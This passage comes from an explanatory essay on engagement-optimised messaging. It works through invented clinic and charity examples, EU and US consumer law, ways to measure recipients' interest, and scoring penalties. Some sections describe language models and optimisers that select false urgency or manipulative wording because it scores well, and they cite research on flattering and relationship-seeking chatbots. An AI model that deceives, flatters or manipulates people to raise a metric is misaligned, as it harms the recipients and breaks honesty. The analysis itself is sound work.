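False urgency, for example, harms honest senders. Suppose that 5 of every 100 messages a person gets are truly urgent, and that their senders always mark them as urgent.

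| Share of the other 95 messages falsely marked urgent | Chance that a message marked urgent really is |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One in five | 21% |
| All | 5% |

In the last row, the word "urgent" carries no information, so recipients can sensibly ignore it. A clinic that really has only one appointment left this month can no longer convey that by text. This is the clearest case of nearly harmless tactics becoming objectionable in combination, since no single false deadline did much damage.

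Ordinary trials also miss this harm. When a sender compares people who get its new message with people who don't, both groups have the same crowded inboxes, so the comparison doesn't reveal the damage other senders have done. The damage its own message does to other senders shows up in their results, if it shows up at all. A clinic that stops exaggerating will treat its own patients better, but they will still read its texts among everyone else's.

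## Where the law draws the line

A law can bind all senders, whereas one honest sender can't stop others from using false urgency. Each law also contains a working definition of unacceptable influence, and we can test those definitions on the clinic's five messages. Suppose the clinic is a private business that charges for visits and has patients in Europe and the United States. The entries below are predictions, not court rulings.

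| Message | AI Act (EU) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Digital Fairness Act (EU, proposed) | Federal Trade Commission tests (US) | Washington State law, if the claim is an email's subject line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | No | No | No | No | No |
| Planning reminder | No | No | No | No | No |
| Guilt appeal | Very unlikely | Only if misleading, or if the pressure is severe | Perhaps, if it appears in an app | Only if misleading | Only if false or misleading |
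| Hidden-cancel reminder | Unlikely | Probably | Very probably | Probably | No |
| False "last chance" | Only if significant harm is likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the clinic knew, or circumstances imply that it did |

All five can apply to the lie, but none clearly applies to the guilt appeal. They differ mainly in what a regulator or patient would have to prove.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has three main elements:

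- *Technique*: the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- *Material distortion*: its aim or effect is to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
- *Significant harm*: this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A false statement about free slots is a deceptive technique. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban include systems that pick up manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback without anyone intending it, so the word "purposefully" does not by itself excuse a clinic whose staff never decided to lie. The lie materially distorted the patient's behavior, because it led her to rearrange her work shift.

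The clinic's messages probably would not meet the third element, because a lost shift is a real loss but hard to call significant harm. Under the guidelines, cumulative effects and people's vulnerability also count, so a system that frightened thousands of poor patients into repeated paid visits would be more likely to meet it. According to the Act's preamble, common advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws, so most marketing is left to consumer law. The law firm Goodwin (2025) similarly concludes that chatbots and customer service assistants face minimal obligations under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative.

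Unlike consumer law, the AI Act isn't limited to selling. It could apply to a political campaign's forged email threads if an AI system produced them and significant harm was likely.

### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or otherwise deceives the average consumer, and is likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The decision can be about using a service as well as buying it, so keeping an appointment counts. A court can order the trader to stop the practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence, so the clinic can't defend itself by saying that software chose the text.

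The directive also blacklists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. The "last chance" text closely fits that description.

Presenting important information unclearly can also be misleading, so the directive probably covers the hidden cancel link. Making it disproportionately hard to end a contract can count as an aggressive practice.

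Guilt appeals are harder to fit into these rules. Pressure is unlawful if it amounts to harassment, coercion or undue influence, and one sentence about other patients is unlikely to reach that level. The blacklist bans only one guilt appeal, telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A receptionist could therefore break that rule by writing "I'll lose my job if you cancel", but not by writing "another patient goes without care".

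### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would repeal the directive, keep its substance, and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, calls it the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years.

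The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, may change it. The current draft would apply 12 months after entering into force and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Article 10 would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, has a similar rule, but it binds only online platforms and leaves out practices that the 2005 directive covers. Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, and a breach would automatically count as unfair.

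Whether Article 10 covers the wording of a message depends on what counts as an interface. The Digital Services Act defines an interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the new law uses the same definition, the pages behind the clinic's hidden cancel link are an interface, and a notification in the clinic's own app is probably part of one. A text message is harder to classify this way because the clinic doesn't operate the software that displays it. Article 10 might therefore cover a guilt appeal sent through the app but not the same appeal sent by text.

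That gap hardly matters for lies, because the rules on misleading practices cover false claims in any medium. It matters more for pressure, where the word "manipulate" could add something to existing law. How much it would add is uncertain, because philosophers have not agreed on what the word means.

The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would be unlawful in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision among them. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The hidden cancel link looks like a complicated way to refuse.

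Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomes the list. She writes that existing law often prohibits these designs, but regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the designs have spread. The Commission could add new patterns to the list without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, approve of that power but object that it covers only the digital part of the blacklist. If the clinic moved a new trick from its app to its paper letters, the Commission could not use the power to ban it there.

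### Personalisation and vulnerability

The rules on personalisation are narrow. Article 12 would prohibit adverts based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the recipient is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data. Health data is sensitive, so a clinic that chose its adverts by diagnosis would risk breaking this rule. The doughnut shop that texts a man when he is least able to resist would probably not break it, unless a court treated his snacking habits as health data.

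The Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. Article 13 restricts personalised prices only where harm is reasonably likely and the trader knows that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

Much therefore depends on who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal would add misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A patient waiting for a cancer result would probably qualify. Ordinary tiredness might not be grave enough, although Domínguez de Olazábal includes exhaustion and loneliness among the states that change how people respond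 to commercial pressure.

Some politicians doubt that the law should divide consumers into average and vulnerable ones. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes the MEP Christel Schaldemose as saying that most people can be deceived online. Optimisers strengthen that objection because they can select eleven at night as the best time to send a message without recording that its recipients are tired. The sender may then exploit a vulnerability without being reasonably certain, or even aware, that it exists.

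The proposal's rules on addictive design also cover notifications. Services would have to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, and Ströbele Romero lists misleading push notifications among them. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This would help regulators act against companion apps that press users to stay after a goodbye, since regulators would not need to show that anyone bought anything.

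The off switch has drawn the most criticism. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies might use the switch as a defence against charges of manipulation. She is right to worry about misleading notifications in particular, because people who don't know a notification is misleading have little reason to look for the switch.

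Other parts of the proposal would require senders to send messages they might prefer not to send. A company would have to remind customers when a free trial ends, and could start charging them only if they expressly agreed. Busch approves, but regrets that trials costing a symbolic euro are exempt.

### The American tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, applies two tests. A message is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

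The "last chance" text is deceptive, and the FTC would not need to prove that the clinic meant to deceive anyone. The hidden cancel link might be unfair as well as deceptive, especially if the clinic charged patients for appointments they had tried to cancel.

The unfairness test resembles the earlier sum of a message's harms and benefits, and the FTC's policy since 1980 has been that a small harm to many people can be substantial. But under the same policy, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so most of the annoyance a message causes, including the guilt from a guilt appeal, does not count toward unfairness.

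A federal law called CAN-SPAM separately bars senders of commercial emails from using a subject line if they know, or circumstances imply that they know, that it is likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about an important fact concerning the email's contents. Political emails are exempt because they are not commercial. An appointment reminder may also be exempt if its main purpose is to confirm an existing booking. Ordinary recipients cannot sue senders who break the rule.

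### "Ends tonight" in Washington State

Washington State's Commercial Electronic Mail Act, passed in 1998, prohibits "false or misleading information in the subject line" of a commercial email (Ballard Spahr, *Evergreen Pastures*, 2026) and lets recipients sue. Customers of the clothing chain Old Navy sued over subject lines announcing that promotions were about to end, alleging that the company later continued or extended them.

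In *Brown v. Old Navy*, a federal court asked the Washington Supreme Court whether the state's commercial email law banned any false or misleading information in a subject line, or only subject lines that hid an email's commercial nature. In April 2025, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the law banned any false or misleading information. The court made an exception for opinion and exaggerated praise, according to McDermott's *Washington’s CEMA amendment is live, but email subject line litigation risk remains* (2026), so "our best sale ever" is probably safe.

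Recipients could claim $500 per email without proving a loss. *Washington Amends State Anti-Spam Law* (Mon, 2026) reports that recipients had filed more than 100 lawsuits by March 2026. The state legislature then narrowed the law and cut the damages to $100 per email. Since 11 June 2026, a plaintiff has had to show that the sender had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that the subject line was false or misleading.

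The original rule suited automated messages because nobody had to identify an author or prove what the author knew. But it could punish a shop that sincerely planned to end a sale on Sunday, sold less than expected and extended the sale on Monday. The new rule gives that shop a better defence.

The lower damages make lying less risky. Suppose the clinic emails 1,000 patients in Washington with its false "last chance" claim as the subject line. It gets 80 more confirmations than with the planning reminder and makes $50 on each, or $4,000. The damages would have been $500,000 under the old rule and are $100,000 under the new one. On these figures, the lie used to be profitable on average only if the clinic's chance of having to pay damages was below 0.8%, and that threshold is now 4%.

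In January 2026 a federal judge ruled in a case against Nike that CAN-SPAM does not displace the Washington rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *Class Actions Target Commercial Emails with False or Misleading Subject Lines* (2026). The question remains unsettled because other companies have raised the same defence, and some federal appeals courts let states enforce only rules that closely resemble the traditional law of fraud, as Morgan Lewis' *Emerging Digital Marketing Risks* (2026) explains. In May another judge let a case against the shoe company Skechers go ahead. The plaintiffs allege that discounts advertised with subject lines such as "Long Weekend Savings End Tonight" continued for a day or more afterwards, according to National Law Review's *No Easy Walkaway* (2026).

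The new requirements apply to any lawsuit filed since 11 June, even if the emails were sent earlier. By mid-July, plaintiffs had filed at least one lawsuit that seemed designed to meet them, McDermott reports. Plaintiffs' lawyers are also turning to laws in California, Florida, Indiana and Maryland, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back*.

### Small distortions and missing authors

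Most of these rules apply to one message or practice at a time, but an optimiser can cause harm through many messages that each have a small effect. Suppose a shop's software chooses slightly misleading wording for each of 200 messages a year, and each message leads 0.2% of customers to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have bought. The shop could point out that any one message had no such effect on 998 of every 1,000 customers. Yet over the year, the messages would produce 40 unwanted purchases for every 100 customers.

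That defence is weak for an outright lie, because a court can judge how an average consumer would understand the words without counting purchases. It is much stronger for an ambiguous phrase or a slightly larger button. A regulator might need to examine all 200 messages to find anything worth prosecuting, and if the wording was personalised, no single customer would have received them all.

The DSA Observatory (2026), which studies EU platform law, makes the related criticism that the 2005 directive and the Digital Services Act address influences on particular choices, but not the conflict of interest that produces them, in which companies gain by extracting time, attention and money from users. This seems right, but a conflict of interest is hard to prohibit, since every shop wants its customers' money. A rule on how companies select messages might be more workable. For example, it could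 make it unlawful to choose messages by response rate without checking them for false claims.

Existing law offers some ways to address this. The FTC can add up small injuries, and Article 10's ban on "operating" a manipulative interface might cover a system that keeps generating slightly misleading screens. Either approach would still require evidence of the overall pattern.

The lack of a human author is a smaller problem, because neither EU consumer law nor the FTC's deception test requires intent. It matters more under Washington's new knowledge requirement, because a retailer whose software writes thousands of subject lines a day could truthfully say that nobody there had read the false ones. The law's reference to objective circumstances may defeat that excuse, since a retailer presumably knows when its own sales end, but it would help less against a misleading hint that no one had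 noticed.

### Logs as evidence

A sender's own records could supply much of the missing proof. The clinic's system could log its objective, every draft it tested and the results.

| Record | What it could help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score and its weights | What the clinic set the system to achieve, and whether lies carried any penalty | Whether anyone foresaw the lie |
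| Results of random tests | How many people acted differently because of the wording | Whether the wording misled them or helped them |
| Every draft, including the losers | Whether selection favoured certain kinds of claim | Whether the claims were false |
| Who looked at the results, and when | What staff had the chance to know | What they understood |

The test results may be the most valuable evidence. EU law often depends on whether people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, which is hard to establish from one customer's testimony but which an A/B test measures directly. In the clinic's test, the false message got 120 more confirmations per 1,000 patients than the plain reminder. That alone doesn't show anything improper, since the planning reminder also changed 40 decisions per 1,000. A regulator would also need the booking calendar, which shows the free slots.

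The losing drafts matter because comparing them with the winners shows what the system selected for. In the earlier example with 20 drafts per test, 2% of the drafts but 33% of the winners falsely announced a last chance. A regulator who saw only the winning messages could find the lies, but couldn't tell that the procedure had made them about 16 times as common. The regulator couldn't learn from the log why a reward model scored a particular phrase highly, but wouldn't need to know that to make the comparison.

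Outsiders can sometimes check claims in mass emails without the sender's records. Anyone who kept the Skechers emails, for example, could check whether an offer that ended "tonight" was still there the next day. Outsiders depend much more on the sender's records when messages are personalised.

Logs can also clear a sender. A retailer with a dated plan to end its sale on Sunday has good evidence that it didn't know its subject line was false. McDermott advises businesses to preserve their campaign evidence. But if keeping records is voluntary, a sender with something to hide will keep as few as it can. EDRi (2026) therefore wants EU law to require services to keep design logs and run fairness tests, and to let regulators assess data on optimisation.

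The 2005 directive already offers a simpler remedy for factual claims. A court can require a trader to produce evidence that a claim is accurate, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The clinic would then have to show that it had no other appointments that year, whether a receptionist or a language model wrote the text.

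## Measures that track the recipient's interest

The clinic can tell from its logs how many patients confirmed because of the wording, but not how many were better off for it. For that, it needs evidence of the *recipient's interest*, meaning what a person gains or loses from the message by their own informed judgement. It could look at unsubscriptions, decisions people later reverse, what they say weeks later, whether a message still works once they know how the clinic chose it, and long-run outcomes. Each measure is incomplete, and an optimiser could improve most of them without helping anyone.

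### Why behaviour can't settle what people want

A company that wants to please its users can still fail them by offering more of whatever they consume. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she is hoping that someone will take it away.

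Their model divides a person into an impulsive self, which takes the next item whenever it appeals, and a reflective self, which weighs each item against other uses of the time. For someone who opens an app from a notification, let

- v be the average value of an item to her reflective self while she still wants more,
- W be the value of what she would otherwise be doing,
- q be the chance, after each item, that she still wants more, and
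- p be the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive self and keeps her there after she has had enough.

On average she looks at

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items per visit, and her net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If she expects the net benefit to be negative, she stops opening the app. The table gives an invented example in which v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Version of the app | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
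|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More compulsive still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 (she has quit, because a visit would cost her 0.5) |

Two of these versions get seven items per visit, but one is worth seven times as much to her as the other. The company can't tell them apart by the length of her visits. As the app becomes more compulsive, her use rises steadily until she quits.

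The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is debatable, since a treat can be worth having even if it breaks a resolution. But there is experimental evidence that people can use an app more than is good for them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. These people's reported well-being rose, and they used Facebook much less afterwards. If their earlier use had been right for them, a month without it should have made them worse off.

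### Unsubscriptions and complaints

Unsubscriptions and complaints show that a message displeased recipients enough for them to act, and software can easily log both. These measures revealed the harm done by the Danish charity's reminder. But many households that disliked their energy reports never opted out, and a patient who believes the clinic's lie has no reason to complain.

Unsubscriptions are also rare, so a trial can easily miss a change in them. *Should I send this notification* (2022) reports an experiment in which raising the limit on notifications without filtering them slightly increased daily users. The number of people the app could still reach seemed to fall, but so few changed their settings that this could have been chance. The share of notifications that people opened clearly fell. A sender can therefore detect a problem earlier from a falling open rate than from unsubscriptions.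 Senders can also act on inactivity. According to *Behavioral Scientist*, the language app Duolingo tells people who haven't practised for five days that its reminders don't seem to be working, and stops sending them for a while.

The company can lower the unsubscribe count by making it harder to unsubscribe, as the example with the notification switch showed. An optimiser can also lower it by learning which recipients never unsubscribe and sending the extra messages to them. One check is to give a random sample of recipients a one-tap unsubscribe button at the top of each message. If they unsubscribe at a much higher rate than everyone else, the ordinary count understates how many people want the messages to stop.

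### Decisions that people reverse

A customer who returns a purchase, or a patient who confirms an appointment and then misses it, may not have wanted the purchase or appointment even though they responded to the message. The sender usually has records of returns and missed appointments already, and only has to wait until the refund period or the appointment has passed and link those records to its message log.

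The comparison should be between randomly assigned versions of the message. At the invented clinic, 620 of every 1,000 patients confirm after the plain reminder, and 40 of those miss the visit. After the false "last chance" text, 740 confirm and 130 miss it. The false text therefore produces 120 extra confirmations but only 30 extra attended visits, because 90 more patients confirm and then miss the visit. This is harder to see from the missed share of confirmed visits, which rises from 6% to 18%.

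Many regrets never appear in such records, because few people bother to return a cheap pair of socks and a lost shift can't be returned at all. Some reversals are also good, as when a recovered patient cancels and frees a slot. An optimiser rewarded for a low refund rate could favour products too cheap to be worth returning, and the company could make its refund form longer. The clinic can guard against this by counting cancellations and missed visits separately, because hiding the cancel link reduces cancellations but increases missed visits.

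### Asking people some weeks later

The most direct method is to ask a random sample of recipients, a few weeks later, whether they are glad or sorry that they got the message. Recipients need to know the relevant facts before they answer. For example, if a clinic's message falsely said that few appointments were left, patients who believed it may be grateful, so the clinic should first tell them that it had free slots every week.

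*RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment on why the delay matters. People got purchase advice from one of two versions of a language model, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that accounted for simulated later outcomes. At first, people gave slightly higher satisfaction ratings to the version trained on immediate feedback, averaging 3.74. After they learned how the purchase had turned out, their ratings of that version fell sharply, below the other version's 3.71.

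Immediate ratings also miss harm that occurs outside the conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations more than a chatbot that avoided relationships. The improvement faded over a month, and users' psychological and social health was no better. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,400 Americans, some of whom had 12 conversations with a flattering chatbot. Ratings of those conversations would not have shown that interacting with people came to feel harder and less satisfying.

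What people say they want can also differ from what holds their attention. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, without knowing which set it came from.

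Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed much more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Neither time spent nor the average rating would have revealed the problem with political tweets.

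Stated preferences also have faults, because they are evidence about the recipient's interest but not about other people's. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what each person wanted to see, hostility towards the reader's own political side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Similarly, a supporter may sincerely endorse a campaign's unfair attack on its opponents.

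People can also fail to notice how a change affected them. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to get their notifications as usual, hourly, three times a day or not at all. Over two weeks of daily surveys, those who got three batches a day were more attentive, less stressed and in a better mood than those who got notifications as usual. Those who got none were more anxious. When asked several weeks later, participants reported no awareness of these effects. Short surveys during a change can detect benefits that a later survey misses, so senders who can run both should.

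A survey is easy to game by choosing whom to ask or by asking just after a pleasant message. It also interrupts people, so the clinic should ask a few hundred patients rather than all of them.

### Telling people how the sender chose the message

A *disclosure test* measures how much of a message's effect remains when recipients know why they got that wording. The sender randomly adds a short explanation to some copies. At the clinic it might read, "We tested five texts and chose this one because more patients confirmed. We have free appointments every week." The share of the effect that survives is

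(confirmations with the explanation − confirmations after the plain reminder) / (confirmations without it − confirmations after the plain reminder).

The planning reminder gets 660 confirmations, 40 more than the plain reminder. If it gets 658 with an explanation, it keeps 38 of those 40, or 95% of its effect. The "last chance" text would probably lose its entire effect, since the explanation contradicts it.

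The test is best at catching deception. It is weaker against friction and guilt, which can still work on people who know about them. An honest message can also lose some of its effect if the explanation irritates people. To allow for that, the clinic could add a similar explanation to the plain reminder.

A sender could pass the test by writing an explanation that nobody understands, such as "personalised for you". Yan's *Push Notifications* repeats the publisher DPG Media's suggestion to tell people why they are getting a notification, for example because they signed up for updates. That is good practice, but it only explains why a person is on the list and leaves out why the wording is urgent. Someone other than the marketing team should write the explanation, then check that recipients can repeat it in their own words.

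### Long-run outcomes and holdout groups

A *holdout group* is a randomly chosen set of people who get no messages, or the old version of them, for months or years. Comparing them with everyone else can reveal effects that appear too slowly for an ordinary test to detect.

Google used long experiments to learn whether showing people more adverts teaches them to ignore adverts. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes the method. While two groups see different adverts, that difference alone affects their clicks, which hides any change in habits. So after about three months, the researchers showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier. To track the change during the experiment, the researchers also showed the new version to a fresh group each day and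 compared that group with the one that had been seeing it all along.

People who had seen poor adverts became less willing to click on any. Google then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although a short test would have favoured more adverts. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both users and the business.

For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how common such reversals are. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the exceptions listed in the paper include the kind of content that optimising for clicks tends to favour.

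| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook switched off some quality controls, including one against clickbait | After a month, most measures of activity were up | After two years, activity was down |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was up |

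YouTube had a similar experience in 2012, when it began to reward watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

Sending fewer notifications doesn't always cause an early loss of engagement. Instagram once chose notifications by predicted clicks, a method that counts people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that choosing them by the difference each one made let it send substantially fewer with no drop in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later change that made notifications more varied, which again reduced the volume and raised engagement rates.

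All these outcomes still measure use, and tracking use for a year instead of a day doesn't make it a measure of benefit. Facebook has kept a small group of users almost free of adverts since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people from inside and outside that group and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month. People who saw adverts spent 9.4% less time on the site, but they typically wanted $31.04 to give it up, compared with $31.95 for people without adverts, a gap that chance could easily explain. Time spent would therefore have exaggerated the harm adverts did to users. Five of the seven researchers work or have worked for Meta, and the survey covered only active users, so it left out anyone the adverts had driven away.

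A newer experiment also suggests that Facebook users tolerate adverts fairly well. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) studied 1,810 participants and hid 82% of the adverts for some of them. Those participants spent only 6% more time on Facebook. Google's finding about search adverts may not apply to every kind of message.

The long-run outcome measured should be the one the message was meant to improve. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video app that showed some users clips of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. Many viewers liked the celebrities, so the app's recommendation software learned to show them related videos, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Counting only how many people watched the reminders would have made the campaign look like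 a success.

Long experiments can be gamed too. An expert described to Sigerson and colleagues how a team might notice that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity.

Small senders may have too few recipients to detect a realistic effect. If a clinic with 20,000 patients kept 5% of them on the plain reminder and about 60% of patients attended, it could reliably detect only a gap in attendance of at least about 4.5 percentage points. Splitting its patients in half would reduce that to about 1.9, which is still as large as the effect of a typical vaccination text. Several clinics could pool their results to detect smaller gaps. A holdout also deprives some people of a message that might help them, so for something like a court date the control group should get the old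 reminder rather than none.

### Who gets counted

If a message is worth $1 to 98% of recipients and costs the other 2% $20 each, the average gain still looks healthy:

0.98 × $1 − 0.02 × $20 = $0.58.

A survey with 60 replies also has about a 30% chance of including none of those 2%. The clinic should decide in advance which patients a message could hurt most, such as those who lose pay when they miss work. It should then survey more of them and report their results separately. If the clinic looks through dozens of small groups after the survey instead, at least one will probably look badly served by chance.

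Measures should also count people who don't respond. A patient who can't come on Tuesday may believe the "last chance" text and give up on seeing a doctor this year. Because she doesn't respond, the clinic's figures count her as unaffected by the message. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short tests have a similar gap, because they include too many of a service's most active users and can miss people who don't visit during the test. The people missed may be the ones who are fed up with the service.

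### A scorecard for the clinic

The scorecard below applies these measures to the clinic's five texts. All the figures are invented and, except for the ranks, are per 1,000 patients. "Glad minus sorry" comes from a survey six weeks later, in which patients are told the facts before they answer. The survey covers both patients who confirmed and those who didn't.

| Message | Confirmed (rank) | Confirmed but missed the visit | Stopped the texts | Extra confirmations that survive disclosure | Glad minus sorry, all patients | Glad minus sorry, patients who lose pay for missed work | Rank by recipient's interest |
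|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 620 (5th) | 40 | 6 | (baseline) | +300 | +250 | 2nd |
| Planning reminder | 660 (4th) | 35 | 7 | 38 of 40 | +340 | +280 | 1st |
| Guilt appeal | 690 (3rd) | 60 | 15 | 40 of 70 | +180 | +40 | 3rd |
| Hidden-cancel reminder | 710 (2nd) | 125 | 9 | 50 of 90 | +150 | −120 | 4th |
| False "last chance" | 740 (1st) | 130 | 8 | 0 of 120 | +20 | −310 | 5th |

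The ranking by recipients' interest is based on the two survey columns, which agree here. In practice they might disagree, and the clinic would then have to decide how much harm to a vulnerable group to accept for a small gain to everyone else.

The lie would rank third, ahead of the guilt appeal, if messages were judged by unsubscriptions alone. Even on the informed survey, it scores just above zero across all patients, because most of them wanted some kind of reminder. The damage is obvious only among patients who lose pay.

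The two rankings are almost opposites, but both place the planning reminder above the plain one. Ranking by response count put these two honest texts in the right order.

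## Limits on what the system may write and send

If the clinic could exclude its three worst texts, it could safely choose between the other two by how many confirmations each gets. It can get closer to that by changing what it scores texts on, banning some texts, restricting what the system learns, having people check the results, or making it easier for patients to refuse, though none of these is enough by itself.

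### Charging for annoyance

The most direct change is to subtract what a message costs its recipients. The system calculates

score = benefit to the sender − λ × cost to recipients

and sends the message only if the score is above zero. With both amounts in dollars, λ is the number of dollars the sender would give up to spare its recipients $1 of cost. At λ = 0 it ignores them, and at λ = 1 it treats their dollar like its own.

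Suppose a charity plans five emails. The figures are invented and are per 1,000 subscribers.

| Email | Money raised | Cost to subscribers | The charity drops it when λ reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| December appeal | $600 | $150 | 4 |
| Flood appeal | $450 | $180 | 2.5 |
| Newsletter with a donation button | $200 | $200 | 1 |
| Reminder a week later | $120 | $240 | 0.5 |
| Second reminder, "You still haven't given" | $60 | $300 | 0.2 |

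With λ at 0.7, the charity drops both reminders, which loses 13% of the money and removes half the cost. At 1.5 it also drops the newsletter, and at 3 it sends only the December appeal.

A shop has no obvious reason to set λ below 1, but a charity might if it can do more good with a dollar than the donor can. By the 2016 estimates for DanChurchAid, an ordinary monthly email left the charity one krone better off and the average donor 1.7 kroner worse off, so the charity would stop sending it once λ reached about 0.6. If the charity counted the full 12.95 kroner of annoyance and ignored what givers gain, it would stop at 0.08, so the choice of what to count as a cost can matter more than the choice of λ.

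A penalty based on the wrong measure can make the method fail entirely. Suppose the clinic subtracts λ confirmations for each patient who opts out of the texts. Its scorecard shows 740 confirmations and 8 opt-outs for the "last chance" lie, and 620 confirmations and 6 opt-outs for the plain reminder. The lie scores highest until λ reaches 60, after which the plain reminder does. The planning reminder, which is best for patients, never wins at any λ. If the clinic instead adds 0.3 points for each patient who is glad in its later survey and subtracts 0.3 for each who is sorry, the planning reminder wins with 762 points to the lie's 746.

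The clinic can't survey patients about every new draft, so a model would have to predict their answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that one platform's predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual survey answers. An optimiser that searches through many drafts will tend to find ones that patients would rate worse than the model predicts.

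The benefit side of the score also needs careful measurement, because many people who respond would have acted without the message. To measure the effect of Instagram's notifications, Meta randomly dropped half of the eligible ones, then trained a model to predict how much each one would change a user's activity.

### Rules that a high score can't override

If the system only deducts points for a false claim, a false message can still win by getting enough confirmations. Suppose the clinic has already removed the guilt appeal and the hidden-cancel reminder, and deducts 100 points for a false claim. The false "last chance" text falls to 640, and the planning reminder wins with 660. Then the language model drafts a more frightening lie that gets 790 confirmations, which scores 690 after the deduction and wins. A rule against false claims would exclude both lies regardless of score.

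Four rules would cover most of the tricks described so far:

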